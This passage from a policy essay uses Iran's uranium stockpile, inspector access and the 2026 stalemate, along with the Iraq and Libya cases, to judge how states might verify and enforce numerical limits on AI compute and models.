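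Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all the uranium is. American officials have focused on highly enriched uranium at Isfahan, one of the sites bombed in 2025. Ruhe reports that some US intelligence assessments contradict the government's claim that Iran moved none of it before those strikes. Israeli intelligence believes that some went to an underground site called Pickaxe Mountain, which neither campaign hit. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong that accounting for the stock after such a long gap would be slow and would depend on how much access inspectors got.

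By mid-November Trump was relying on a naval blockade. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, report that he had come to think more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on Gulf energy sites. Iran wanted Washington to make the first move. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that talks had stalled over uranium enrichment and that the mediators could not rule out renewed fighting.

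EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported on 19 November that IAEA inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran's reasons for keeping them out included security and an American reward for information about its nuclear program. On 7 December the head of its atomic energy organisation said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran was not considering access to the bombed sites. He added that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States, Xinhua reported.

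### How far the cases apply to AI

The three cases don't show how often states that comply are attacked later, because they are among the best-known failures. Other states fared better. South Africa, for example, dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, and nobody invaded it. The United States also led the coercion in all three cases, so some of what went wrong may reflect American politics more than coercion in general.

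These cases are better evidence of how a numerical limit can fail. Iraq and the inspectors could apply the 150 km limit on missile range, and Iran kept to the 3.67% enrichment limit while its deal lasted, but in both cases the coercing side wanted more than the limit covered. Iran's experience also suggests that bombing can end the access inspectors need to verify a limit. Verification might recover more easily after strikes on data centres, because satellites can see a large one being rebuilt. Finished models are harder to find, like Iran's missing uranium, and a state can also copy them.

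All three targets were much weaker than the United States, and none had nuclear weapons. Even so, Iran's ability to threaten Gulf energy supplies helped persuade Trump to hold back. A nuclear-armed AI power could threaten far greater harm. A rival would find it harder to make a believable threat of strikes against such a power, but would also have more reason to stop once it complied.

Civilian uses also affect whether a state will accept a limit. Iraq and Libya lost little of civilian value when they gave up long-range missiles and chemical weapons. But uranium enrichment also makes fuel for power stations, and by 2006 it was clear that Iran would accept no deal that ended it completely. Large AI models have many more civilian uses than enriched uranium does. Under a compute limit, the target's companies would lose business, which the coercer's companies could take if they were exempt.
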